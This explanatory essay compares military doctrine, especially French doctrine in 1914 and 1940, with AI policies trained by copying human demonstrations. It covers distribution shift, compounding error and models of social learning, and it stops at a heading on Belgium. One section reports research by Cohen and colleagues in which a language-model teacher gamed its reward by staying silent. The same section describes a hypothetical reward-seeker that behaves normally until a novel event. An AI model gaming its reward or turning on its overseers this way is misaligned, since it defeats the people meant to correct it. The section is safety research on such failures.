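# When copying past human decisions fails: military doctrine and AI policies under new conditions

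## How armies and AI systems learn from past decisions

Military doctrine is the set of rules an army writes down and teaches about how to fight, based largely on its experience in earlier wars. Many AI systems learn in a similar way. Engineers record what people did in many situations, then train a program to act the same way. Self-driving cars, robot arms and language models are all trained partly by this method. It works well while new situations resemble the recorded ones, but when conditions change, an army or a program may keep applying answers that suited the old conditions.

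It is only a hypothesis that military doctrine and AI policies fail for the same reason, and a loose analogy can make it seem more plausible than it is. Testing it requires a more exact account of what armies and AI systems learn from and how they learn.

### What doctrine is for

*Doctrine* means an organization's taught and written rules for how to act, drawn from past experience. Modern War Institute's *What Is Army Doctrine* repeats the US Army's official definition of doctrine as the fundamental principles by which forces guide their actions in support of national objectives.

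Without doctrine, each commander would have to reason from scratch, which is slow. *Military doctrine, command philosophy and the generation of fighting power* lists tempo, the pace at which a force acts, first among doctrine's tactical benefits. For example, an officer who already knows the usual response to an ambush can spend the first minute giving orders.

The larger gain from doctrine is coordination. *From Moltke to Bin Laden* (Palazzo, 2008) traces modern doctrine to Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian General Staff from 1857 to 1888, who had to mobilize and move large armies by railway. Moltke picked the best graduates of the War Academy, trained them on the staff and rotated them between headquarters and field units. These officers would each solve the same problem in roughly the same way, so one could count on what another would do without asking. Doctrine also gives the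 many peacetime officers who have never fought a war a digest, through manuals and courses, of what others learned from hard experience.

Palazzo collects a century of warnings that doctrine hardens into dogma, the sharpest from the British theorist J. F. C. Fuller, and adds that a uniform outlook leaves an army with fewer options, especially for problems nobody anticipated. The British Army took such worries seriously enough to refuse a formal doctrine until 1989. Palazzo bases that date on a strict definition of doctrine that excludes procedural manuals.

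The definition of doctrine should still include procedures. Written doctrine matters, but what an army has drilled into its people has more effect on how it acts in the moment. *What we disagree about when we disagree about doctrine* (2023) draws on a year's training cycle inside a NATO division and 33 interviews with commanders and staff officers. It records no instance of a staff officer in the headquarters consulting written doctrine. The officers followed standard operating procedures in their daily work and had absorbed the higher principles through experience.

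### Behavior cloning

A *policy* is a rule, written or learned, that maps a situation to an action. "Brake when the light turns red" is a policy, and so is a neural network that takes in a camera image and outputs a steering angle. A *demonstration* is a record of a situation and what a person decided to do in it. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to act as the people in the demonstrations did. In its simplest form, *behavior cloning*, a model learns to predict the human's action from the situation, then takes the action it predicts.

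Suppose a car logs a thousand moments of its owner's summer commute:

| Situation | What the driver did | Moments in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, straight ahead | Held the wheel steady | 890 |
| Dry road, bend to the left | Steered left | 60 |
| Car ahead slows down | Braked | 30 |
| Tractor ahead, oncoming lane free | Stayed behind it | 14 |
| Tractor ahead, oncoming lane free | Overtook | 6 |

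Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes a policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. For a choice among distinct actions, training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Over $M$ demonstrations, that amounts to minimizing

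$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j).$$

The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to what the driver did. In the first three situations, the best solution puts all the probability on the one recorded action. With the tractor, the driver stayed behind 14 times and took a different action 6 times. If $p$ is the probability of staying behind, training minimizes $-(14 \ln p + 6 \ln(1-p))$, which is lowest at $p = 14/20 = 0.7$.

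If human drivers stay behind a tractor 70 percent of the time and otherwise overtake, an AI policy cloned from their decisions reproduces those frequencies. Its training does not assess whether 70 percent is sensible. A version that always picks the most probable action never overtakes, because staying behind is more probable.

The *training distribution* is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, describes the training distribution for a policy that drives in a simulator. The policy copied the simulator's own autopilot instead of a human driver, but the method is the same. The data covered about 3.3 hours of driving. Kieto set quotas for left turns, right turns and straight crossings, but 89 percent of the data still showed straight driving, because a 30-second recording of a turn consists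 mostly of the approach and the exit. Braking made up 2 percent. The data included no traffic or pedestrians, and the weather never changed.

A situation is *out of distribution* when the training data cover it thinly or not at all. Pedestrians are clearly out of distribution for Kieto's policy. Turns were present in the data but rare, and the policy's error on right turns stayed about twice as high as on straight road. If the policy encountered a pedestrian, it would still output throttle, brake and steering values, because nothing in behavior cloning makes it do otherwise. Engineers have to add a mechanism for *abstention*, in which a policy stops or hands the decision to someone else.

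### Two ways for a situation to be new

If a driving policy cloned from a summer commute drives the same route on the first snowy morning in December, the bends are in the same places, but the steering and braking it learned no longer produce the same results. This is an example of *outside change*, meaning new conditions caused by the world or an opponent rather than by the policy's own actions.

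The cloned policy can fail even on a dry road. Suppose it steers slightly too little in the left bend, and the car ends up half a meter closer to the verge. The owner never let the car get there, so the record has no example of how to steer back. The policy's next steering value is a worse guess, which takes the car even further from anything in the record. In this *self-caused drift*, a policy's own small errors lead it into situations its demonstrators never met. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the length of the drive. The resulting mismatch is called covariate shift, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists it among the main obstacles to trustworthy use of cloned policies.

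Policies that copy past decisions tend to drift, but good data can prevent it. Kieto's policy made 20 decisions a second and drove on its own for hours without a collision, on both familiar and new routes. It sometimes left the road and steered back, although nobody had recorded such recoveries for it to learn from. Kieto watched these runs but did not score them. The policy also received lane positions directly from the simulator's map, information that a car on a real road may not have.

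Drift and outside change need different remedies. More examples of steering back from the verge would correct a car's drift but wouldn't help it handle snow. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats the two problems separately in a simulated drone. To counter drift, it trains the policy to match both the expert's action and how that action would change if the situation were slightly different. To handle outside change, it adds a controller that compares the drone's predicted motion with its real motion and corrects for the difference. In practice the two problems occur together, as when snow makes a car slide into a position that no demonstration covers.

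An opponent is the worst kind of outside change because, unlike snow, an opponent can target a policy's weaknesses. Suppose a policy fails in one of every hundred situations in its record. If conditions stay the same, it will fail about 1 percent of the time. But if an opponent can find that one situation and create it at will, the policy may fail every time, and the average from the record no longer predicts how often it will fail. Even a self-driving car can face this problem. A teenager who discovers that the car stops for anyone who dangles a foot off the curb can keep it stopped at a crossing for as long as they like.

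*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitation when the way the world responds to actions may change arbitrarily after training. Its guarantees depend on the learner being able to decline to act and having recordings from the new conditions, though nobody needs to label the correct actions in them. Both requirements are hard to meet for a commander under surprise attack, who has few such recordings yet and whose decision to wait also affects the battle.

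### What a record of actions leaves out

Demonstrations are easy to collect because, as Santana points out, the person recording them needs no access to the expert's decision-making. This causes problems later because the recordings leave out the expert's reasons. The driver in the table stayed behind the tractor 14 times, perhaps because the sun was low, there was a crest ahead, or there was no hurry, but the log doesn't include any of this. It also omits options the driver considered and rejected. If a condition never varied, such as dry tarmac, the data can't show whether it influenced the driver's decisions, because there are no cases without it for comparison.

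*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) formally describes how a model trained to copy an expert can predict the expert's decisions very well in training and still be brittle when hidden conditions change, because it relies on correlations that may not hold afterward.

An experiment in *CUPID* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for robots, shows how a policy that copies human decisions can fail when conditions change. A robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The human demonstrators either slid the bin or picked it up and placed it, and they slid it twice as often. A policy trained to copy them always slid it. The experimenters then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable and which the robot could not perceive. The policy failed in every trial. Picking up the bin would have worked, and the demonstrations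 included that method, but nothing in them connected the choice of method with the bin's weight. After the experimenters removed demonstrations that had contributed to the failures and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of trials.

Armies also lose conditions from their records. *What we disagree about when we disagree about doctrine* summarizes an example from Eden's 2004 history of American nuclear planning. After the Second World War, planners made some attempts to understand the fires that nuclear weapons would start, but over time they came to calculate only blast damage. Handbooks passed on the blast method, and with no nuclear war to contradict its predictions, concern about fire faded.

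Unlike a table of situations and actions, a manual can state the reason for a rule, and officers who remember that reason can tell when it no longer applies.

### How an army differs from a cloned policy

An army debates its lessons and chooses among them. Palazzo describes the British refusal of doctrine as a deliberate decision that grew out of real debate among officers after the Boer War of 1899 to 1902. Because an army can choose, it can learn from a single battle or dismiss plain evidence from a whole campaign. A cloned policy does neither, because ordinary behavior cloning gives every demonstration equal weight. In the bin experiment, people, not the policy, rebalanced the data.

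Commanders can also order an army to change. The U.S. Army's *Army publishes doctrinal primer on the profession of arms* recounts that the plan was to merge a new manual on the military profession with an existing one, until General George decided that a shorter, separate book would serve better. Such an order changes the text at once, but officers change much later, if at all. In the NATO division, officers from several nations worked from identical manuals and understood them differently. Copies of a cloned policy don't differ in this way. When the policy is retrained and installed everywhere, every copy changes together, but all the copies also share the same blind spots.

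Unless a policy is retrained, its behavior changes only when its input does. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) distinguish retraining from new input in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics. New observations can alter a robot's next action without changing its parameters, the numbers set in training. A robot whose camera shows that a mug has moved may reach for the new place, but it has not learned a new grasp. Pasting a page of today's news into a conversation likewise gives a language model new input without changing its parameters.

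Armies and AI systems also differ in how they can be tested. Engineers can run a policy thousands of times, though only under conditions that somebody thought to set up. Armies seldom fight, and their exercises are a doubtful substitute. One general in the NATO interviews said that a commander must be ready to send tanks through a forest in single file if necessary. But the general said no commander had ever given such an order in an exercise, because exercises follow scripts with fixed training objectives that leave no room for it. Exercises like these tend to confirm doctrine, as French ones did before 1940.

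Few deployed AI systems rely only on copying human decisions. Some have hand-written rules that override the learned policy. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes robots in which a planner reconsiders what to do as the scene changes and calls on skills learned from demonstrations, so it can make new plans from skills the robot already has. Others are trained first by imitation and then by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries actions and is rewarded for good outcomes. Gao and colleagues note that the same policy can go through both stages, and language models commonly do. They first learn to predict human-written text, and rewards then change what they produce. When such a system fails under new conditions, copying is only one of several possible causes.

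### Four questions for every case

Four questions let us compare two seemingly dissimilar things, an army in 1940 and a robot arm with a recycling bin, and see where the comparison fails.

1. What did the army or the policy copy? The answer covers whose decisions they were, under which conditions people made them, and whether any reasons came along with the actions.
2. What changed? Snow, drift and a scheming opponent call for different remedies, and a real failure may involve more than one.
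3. Which novelty signals existed? A *novelty signal* is evidence, available at the time, that present conditions differ from those behind the policy. "At the time" rules out hindsight. The shifted weight in the bin gave the robot no signal at all before the first push.
4. What adaptation followed? An army can rewrite its doctrine or replace a commander. Engineers can retrain a policy, give it new input or make it abstain. The date matters as much as the remedy, since an excellent manual that comes out after the armistice can help only in the next war, when conditions may have changed again.

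## What theory predicts about copying in a changing world

Two groups of researchers have worked out mathematically when copying fails. Anthropologists and biologists study what happens when the copied behavior goes out of date, and often assume that animals and people copy it perfectly. Machine learning theorists study imperfect copying, mostly in a world that stays the same. An army or a deployed AI system can face both problems at once.

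### Rogers' paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers imagined a species called the snerdwump, whose environment has two possible states. A different behavior is right in each. Some snerdwumps learn the right behavior for themselves, at some loss of fitness, while the others copy a random member of the previous generation.

Suppose the right behavior has a payoff of 1 and the wrong one has a payoff of −1. Learning for oneself always gives the right answer but reduces the payoff by 0.2, so a learner ends up with 0.8. Copying has no such reduction. Each generation has a 0.1 chance of a disturbance, after which either behavior is equally likely to be right. A behavior that somebody learned before a disturbance is therefore worth 0 on average afterward.

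A lone copier does well. Everyone it could copy learned for themselves one generation ago, so the information still holds with probability 0.9, and the copier gets 0.9 instead of 0.8. Natural selection then makes copying more common, and copiers start to copy other copiers. If a share $p$ of the population copies, the chance that a copied behavior was first learned $\tau$ generations ago is $p^{\tau-1}(1-p)$, and the chance that no disturbance has happened since is $0.9^\tau$. Adding up all the possible ages gives the copier's average payoff:

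$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{\infty} p^{\tau-1}(1-p)\,0.9^{\tau} = \frac{0.9\,(1-p)}{1-0.9\,p}.$$

| Share who copy | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Everybody | 0 | – | 0 |

The population settles where copiers and those who learn for themselves do equally well. About 44 percent learn for themselves, 56 percent copy, and everyone averages 0.8, the same as if nobody could copy. The tutorial *The evolution of social learning* points out that this result, known as Rogers' paradox, contradicts the common claim that culture makes a population better off on average. The population would do slightly better with only 30 percent copying, but then each learner would gain by switching to copying, so the share of copiers would rise until it reached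 56 percent.

If the chance of a disturbance is 0.2, even a lone copier gets only 0.8, and copying no longer has an advantage. If the chance is 0.01, 96 percent of the population copies, and the behavior they copy is on average 25 generations old. The average payoff is still 0.8, but only 4 percent of the population is watching the environment when it changes.

*The Evolution of Social Learning Strategies* (2009) describes learners as information producers and copiers as information scroungers. An army can scrounge by adopting the methods of the last war's winner, which lets it avoid experimenting. But if every army does this, no army's methods reflect what has changed since that war. The model fits less well inside a single army. The model's snerdwumps end up with too many copiers because copying benefits each individual, whereas a general staff can keep the share of copiers near 30 percent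 by ordering some officers to study current conditions, whether or not that helps their careers.

### Copiers that check what they copy

The copiers in Rogers' model never notice that a behavior has stopped working. *Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) models copiers that can. A critical social learner copies first and learns for itself only if the copied behavior proves unsatisfactory.

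Suppose every snerdwump copies a behavior, checks it immediately without losing any payoff, and learns for itself only if the behavior is wrong. The copied behavior is wrong only 5 percent of the time, when a disturbance has just made the other behavior right. Because only that 5 percent lose 0.2 to learning, the average payoff rises from 0.8 to 0.99. *Does Culture Evolve?*, a set of Stanford course notes, includes a harsher version in which learning for oneself lowers the payoff by 0.2 and works only half the time. In that version, a population of independent learners averages 0.3 and a population of critical copiers about 0.85.

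All of this gain depends on checking whether the copied behavior works. A forager who eats a bad root may know by evening, but an army may not find out that its doctrine has stopped working until it is at war, when the loss from checking is far greater than 0.2.

Other replies to Rogers change what copiers gain or whom they copy. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori, 2017) summarizes several. Boyd and Richerson argued that there is no paradox if the only benefit of copying is to save the effort of learning. Copying can raise the average if it also makes people's own learning easier or more accurate. Rendell and colleagues ran a computer tournament in which strategies competed to find the best of many options whose payoffs kept changing. A player could use an option it knew, try a new one, or copy another player. The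 winner, discountmachine, was the most effective copier and beat strategies that combined copying with learning for themselves.

Copying did well there because the players filtered the information for each other. They mostly used options that produced good results, so a copier picked up options that somebody had already tested. Behavior cloning has no such filter because it treats good and bad decisions alike.

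It also matters whether a copier stores what it copied. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, simulated foragers learning which mushrooms were poisonous. Copying a wrong action led to one mistake, but a forager who adopted a wrong belief could keep making mistakes. In simple environments, foragers with poor perception did worse with borrowed beliefs than without them. The rule for which mushrooms were poisonous never changed, so the simulations don't directly test the effect of outdated information. But doctrine and cloned policies both store what they copied, so a mistake in either can recur in the same way.

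### An AI that copies everyone

People now also copy AI systems that learned from people. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added such a system to Rogers' model. They simulated 1,000 people in a world where the right behavior changed with probability 0.01 per step. People could learn for themselves, which worked about 63 percent of the time, or copy another person or the AI without penalty. Those who were right survived slightly more often, and newcomers inherited a survivor's way of learning. The model represented the AI only by its chance of being right, which was set to the population's average after every step.

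In the long run, the population did no better than one in which nobody copied. Making the AI easier to learn from or more reliable than human sources didn't change this.

Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies. When they withheld the AI whenever people could expect to do better on their own, people used it much less, but the average didn't change. The average rose when people could look at the AI's answer and then decide whether to learn for themselves (critical social learning), though it rose less when the world changed very fast. Updating the AI less often did no harm up to a point, but updating it too rarely lowered the average, especially in fast-changing worlds.

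An AI that could also investigate the world for itself raised the average considerably if its investigations took few resources and were usually right. If they took few resources but were often wrong, the AI did harm unless people checked its answers.

Copying the AI may also weaken people's own ability to learn. In one version of the simulation, each use of the AI cut a person's chance of learning successfully by 10 percent. When the AI was the only source to copy, the population ended up worse off than critical copiers without this handicap. When people could also copy each other, they went back to copying each other and stayed well informed. These simulations contain no language model, so they can show which mechanisms to look for but not how strong those mechanisms are in real life.

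### How small errors add up

Rogers' copiers lose out only because the world changes. With self-caused drift, the world stays the same and the copy is at fault.

Take a driving policy that makes 100 decisions per drive and gets 1 percent of them wrong in situations its demonstrator met. If a mistake had no after-effects, we would expect one wrong decision per drive. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, and every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then spoils 100 decisions, a first mistake at step 2 spoils 99, and so on. Each has at most a 1 percent chance of happening, so the expected number of wrong decisions is at most

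$$0.01 \times (100 + 99 + \dots + 1) = 0.01 \times 5050 = 50.5.$$

For $T$ steps and an error rate $\varepsilon$, the sum is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, which grows roughly with the square of $T$. A drive of 50 steps gives 12.75, about a quarter of the sum for 100 steps. The sum overcounts, because only one mistake per drive can be the first. Corrected for this, the figure for 100 steps is about 37, still far more than one.

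Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound of this kind in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) gives it in the simpler form $T^2\varepsilon$. In our example that is 100, so the bound holds even if the car gets every decision wrong. The same paper introduced DAgger, a training method that reduces the growth from quadratic to linear by asking the expert what to do in the situations the policy reaches.

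### When drift stops mattering and when it explodes

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that behavior cloning's penalty for length can disappear, even though the quadratic bound had made the method look unsuitable for long tasks. They used the logarithmic loss from the commuter example and analyzed whole drives instead of single steps.

Their argument starts from the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the drive. Until the first departure the two drives are identical, so it makes no difference whether we count departures on the demonstrator's drives or on the policy's own. The policy's expected loss is at most the largest total score at stake, $R$, times this chance. The chance needn't grow with the length of the drive, because longer recordings also give the policy more decisions to learn from. With $N$ recorded drives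 and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The number of steps doesn't appear in this bound. With a million candidate policies, about 14,000 recorded drives keep the loss to 1 percent of $R$ with 95 percent confidence, whether a drive has 100 steps or 10,000. If the score depends only on arriving safely, $R$ is fixed and the length of the drive has no effect. If every step earns a score, $R$ and the bound on the loss grow with the number of steps, but only linearly.

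This guarantee holds only if the demonstrator's own policy is among the candidates, the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model uses the same parameters at every step, as most models do. Quadratic growth can return if each step has separate parameters. The number of demonstrations needed can also grow quadratically if the demonstrator varies, like the driver who sometimes overtook the tractor. Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the cloned policies did no worse on longer tasks.

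The argument also requires the policy to match the demonstrator exactly most of the time. That is possible when the actions are words or chess moves, but a steering angle will always be off by some fraction of a degree. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control tasks in which the error in use grows exponentially with the number of steps, $T$. This error is at least proportional to the best achievable training error times $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling. The exponential factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

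In these tasks, the effect of any disturbance dies away whether the expert is in control or nobody is. But the recordings are consistent with two possible worlds, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell which one it is in. Each expert's corrections would make the other world unstable. Whatever simple, smooth policy the learner chooses, small errors will grow in one of the two worlds. In a simulation of such a task, a controller that did nothing made larger errors than the cloned policies at first but smaller ones in the end.

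Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that a policy can avoid this exponential growth in error by committing to short sequences of actions, provided the system is stable when left alone. If it isn't, adding noise to the expert's actions in some recordings helps, because the data then show how the expert corrects small deviations.

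The exponential result concerns the worst case, so it rules out a general guarantee for simple policies with continuous actions but doesn't mean that any particular robot will fail. Foster's walking robot had continuous actions and did no worse on longer runs, and Kieto's simulated car drove for hours without a collision.

### Why more demonstrations don't protect against outside change

All these guarantees assume that the policy acts in the same world as the demonstrator. In Foster's formula, unlimited demonstrations reduce the loss to zero, but that loss is measured relative to the demonstrator under the old conditions.

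Suppose every recording of human drivers comes from a dry road. Two candidate policies agree on all dry roads, but on ice one brakes gently and the other brakes hard. Both have the same loss on the recordings, and a million more dry drives would not change that. Which one training produces depends on how engineers built the model rather than on what the drivers did.

Even a perfect copy can fail after a change. In the two worlds of Simchowitz and colleagues, each expert is stable in its own world, but a perfect copy of the first expert would be unstable in the second. The copying error is zero, as it is for Rogers' snerdwumps, so the failure comes entirely from the change.

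Demonstrations help if people record them under the new conditions, but this requires them to foresee the change or collect data after it happens. Until those demonstrations exist, a cloned policy can at best detect that conditions have changed and stop.

### Staying close to a model of human behavior

The reward in reinforcement learning seldom captures everything designers want, so they often penalize a system for straying from the policy it first learned by imitation, called the base policy. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described this as the practice for all leading language models at the time, and showed why the penalty may protect least in new situations.

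The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice, with a base policy $\beta$ and a new policy $\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

in units called nats. If the new policy always takes an action to which the base policy gives probability $q$, the cost is $\ln(1/q)$. An action with a probability of one in a thousand costs 6.9 nats. An action with probability zero costs infinitely many, so any limit on the divergence forbids it.

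This would be strong protection if the base policy were the actual human. Someone who would never switch off a fire alarm gives that action probability zero. But the base policy is only a model of that person, and a well-built model doesn't give an action zero probability just because the record lacks an example of it. In an unfamiliar situation, it has to give some probability to many different actions. A reward-seeking system can then pick whichever of them scores highest while diverging from the base policy by only a few nats.

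Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal learner that considers every computer program as a possible description of the human and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof relies on the same kind of tie as the two policies on ice. For every program that fits the record, there is another that fits equally well. It behaves identically until some event that has never happened, then pursues the reward as hard as it can. The second program gets less weight only because it is longer, and the extra length limits how far, in nats, the reward-seeking system must diverge from the learner's predictions to behave that way. If the event is easy to describe, this limit is low.

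As the training data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

No real system is such an ideal learner, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They trained it to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the original model playing the student. They rewarded the teacher when the student's replies sounded positive, and capped the teacher's divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

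The trained teacher often said nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its permitted divergence from the original model in the first few turns, to establish the silence. Staying silent then required little further divergence, because the original model gives a high probability to continuing a pattern. A limit of 10 nats is enough to allow behavior that has a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the original model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the original model over the teacher with a 20-nat limit 89 percent of the time.

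The experiment supports the claim that a small budget allows simple behavior that no human would show. It didn't test whether the highest-reward behavior is generally simple, which the proof also requires. It also didn't test changes in outside conditions, because the conversation was ordinary.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps every model of the human that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two models of a driver remain. On a dry bend, both give steering left a probability of 98 percent, so the imitator does too. On the first icy bend, one model gives braking 90 percent and coasting 10 percent, and the other gives the reverse, so the imitator gives each 10 percent. In the remaining 80 percent of cases, it asks a human for help instead of acting.

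If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would. It therefore assigns zero probability to anything the human would never do, and the KL limit works as intended. Requests for help also become rarer over time.

Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build this imitator for a large model. Training several models and comparing their answers might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility. The method also needs an available human who knows what to do. If the human's knowledge is out of date, the system will ask for help and get an outdated answer.

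## The French army in 1914 and 1940

In August 1914 the French army attacked along most of its front and took about 200,000 casualties in four days. After the war it built a doctrine of firepower, caution and central control to avoid such losses. This was nearly the opposite of its 1914 doctrine, so the army had learned from its losses, but in 1940 Germany defeated it in six weeks. Historians disagree about how much the new doctrine contributed to that defeat.

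### The all-out attack of 1914

French officers called their prewar doctrine *offensive à outrance*, the all-out offensive. Cosson (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (France)*, dates its rise in the high command to 1906 to 1911. Its supporters believed that morale decided battles, and they wanted to drill conscripts until a bayonet charge became automatic. The annual maneuvers did little to correct them because the exercises took little account of what defenders' fire would do to attackers.

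The army already had evidence about that fire. Russia and Japan had fought in Manchuria in 1904 and 1905 with modern rifles, machine guns and artillery, and foreign armies sent observers. The battlefield looked empty to them because the soldiers were hiding in trenches and shelters. Fighting went on day and night for a week at a time, with heavy losses and no decisive result. In August 1906 the French General Staff issued a 12-page paper on what the war meant for infantry tactics, *Enseignements à tirer, au point de vue des procédés de combat* (Ministère de la Guerre, 1906). Another French study concluded that even troops willing to sacrifice any number of lives could hardly break a front with powerful weapons and field defenses. The Modern War Institute quotes the study in its discussion of a 2006 chapter by the historian Jonathan Bailey.

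Van Evera (1984), in *Cult of the Offensive*, writes that Europeans largely overlooked such lessons. Cosson's account, that French officers understood what they read and recoiled from it, fits the written record better. A 1905 law had cut military service to two years, which left less time for training. There were methods for teaching soldiers to use initiative, but they looked complicated and seemed to threaten officers' authority. The all-out offensive offered a simple drill and the hope of winning before the armies dug trenches.

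The evidence from Manchuria was also less clear than it looks today, because Japan had attacked and won. Bailey argues that Japanese attacks succeeded only where Russian morale collapsed, but an officer who already believed that morale decided battles could see the same attacks as proof.

In 1914 the results were terrible. Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914* reports that an elite colonial corps had more than 7,000 men killed on August 22 at Rossignol, in the Belgian Ardennes. *Unjustly Accused* puts French casualties by the end of the month at just over 210,000, including 4,778 officers, a tenth of the army's officers.

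Even so, doctrine may not be solely to blame. Theatrum Belli compares the French and German infantry regulations and finds them much alike, since both praised attack and warned about modern firepower. It blames Joseph Joffre, the French commander-in-chief, for ordering a general attack before he knew where the Germans were, and it also blames training. Germany had trained three yearly intakes of conscripts by one consistent method, while French regulations changed often and officers treated them as optional. This account relies on the papers of a general who had quarreled with Joffre's circle, so it isn't neutral. The lectures glorifying attack were also doctrine, and officers had absorbed them better than the regulations.

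Unlike a cloned policy, the French army could disregard its most recent demonstrations, and in both versions it did. It set aside those from the Russo-Japanese War in Manchuria in favor of an idea of war that drew on Napoleon's campaigns.

### How the victories of 1918 became methodical battle

The infantry changed quickly under fire. Passmore (2026), in *Au contact*, describes how soldiers began to spread out into small groups without orders, and headquarters accepted a version of this in 1916. Philippe Pétain, who took command in 1917, divided the infantry into still smaller squads but set rules that limited improvisation. He also copied the German method of defending in several lines, one behind another. According to *The French Army and the Military Revolution of the First World War* (2014), the French army was more powerful and more mobile than its opponent by 1918.

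After the war, the army turned this experience into written doctrine. Campbell and McIntyre (2018) report in *A Policy of Defeat* that French studies focused on a few battles France had won in 1918. The German army set up at least 57 committees and also studied its defeats.

Learning from successes is often sensible, and it helped the copiers in Rendell and colleagues' computer tournament. But the victories of 1918 came from heavy artillery and careful preparation, against an army that had worn itself out attacking. The French couldn't tell from those victories whether the same methods would work against an enemy that moved faster than they could prepare.

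The resulting doctrine was *bataille méthodique*, or methodical battle. In an attack, a higher headquarters divided the ground into successive lines. Artillery bombarded the enemy, then infantry and tanks moved up to the next line and halted while the guns prepared for another advance. Under the 1936 instructions, which Ng quotes in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the "Mechanical Force"*, the command decided in advance "the average speed of the attack, the length of halts on the objectives" and much else. In defense, troops held a continuous front. If the enemy broke through, some units sealed the gap (*colmatage*) while others gathered for a counterattack.

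All of this depended on central control of the artillery. Under a 1926 regulation, a commander who handed out all the guns to subordinate units was abdicating command. Telephones and couriers could carry the orders for such a battle, and Campbell and McIntyre report that the army spent only 0.15 percent of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939.

The French army openly acknowledged that its doctrine came from the First World War. Doughty (1974), in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, quotes the introduction to the army's revised instructions, which kept the body of doctrine "objectively fixed, on the morrow of victory" as the authorized guide. The same manual compared a tank facing an anti-tank gun to an infantryman facing a machine gun in that war.

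Passmore cautions that the army was divided over this doctrine. Officers had argued since before 1914 about how much freedom to give small units, and the instructions of 1921 were already a compromise. When General Maxime Weygand consulted senior officers in the 1930s, many complained that the rules were too rigid. Passmore sees a shift toward initiative and maneuver in the 1936 version, while Campbell and McIntyre call it more restrictive than before, but all three agree that central control survived. In 1935 General Maurice Gamelin, by then head of the army, required serving officers to get approval for their articles, books and lectures, which made alternatives harder to discuss.

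### Why methodical battle suited a conscript army

The First World War had killed so many Frenchmen and prevented so many births that the yearly intakes of recruits from 1936 to 1940 were only about half their normal size. Parliament had also cut each recruit's service to 18 months in 1923 and one year in 1928, before restoring it to two years in 1935. In wartime, most soldiers would be reservists who had trained briefly and long ago.

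In 1925, five of eight French corps commanders doubted that reserve sergeants could lead even a small combat group. Methodical battle required little judgment from these sergeants, because headquarters decided when to attack and how far to go. The army also expected heavy artillery support to save lives, and a slow war to give France time to mobilize and its allies time to arrive.

Politics also worked against large armored units. Many French republicans believed in the "nation in arms", an army of citizens who would fight hard to defend their country but not for a dictator or a foreign adventure. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, proposed a fast armored force of 100,000 professional volunteers. The Socialist leader Léon Blum later said that he had been drawn to the tanks but firmly opposed the professional army. Every war minister from 1932 to 1940 opposed the plan, as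 did the top generals. Doughty concludes that France rejected large armored units without properly studying their merits, partly because de Gaulle had tied them to a professional army, which many people hated.

The people who wrote the doctrine had good reasons for it. But those reasons depended on battles leaving enough time for headquarters to plan, orders to travel and guns to move.

### The plan for Belgium

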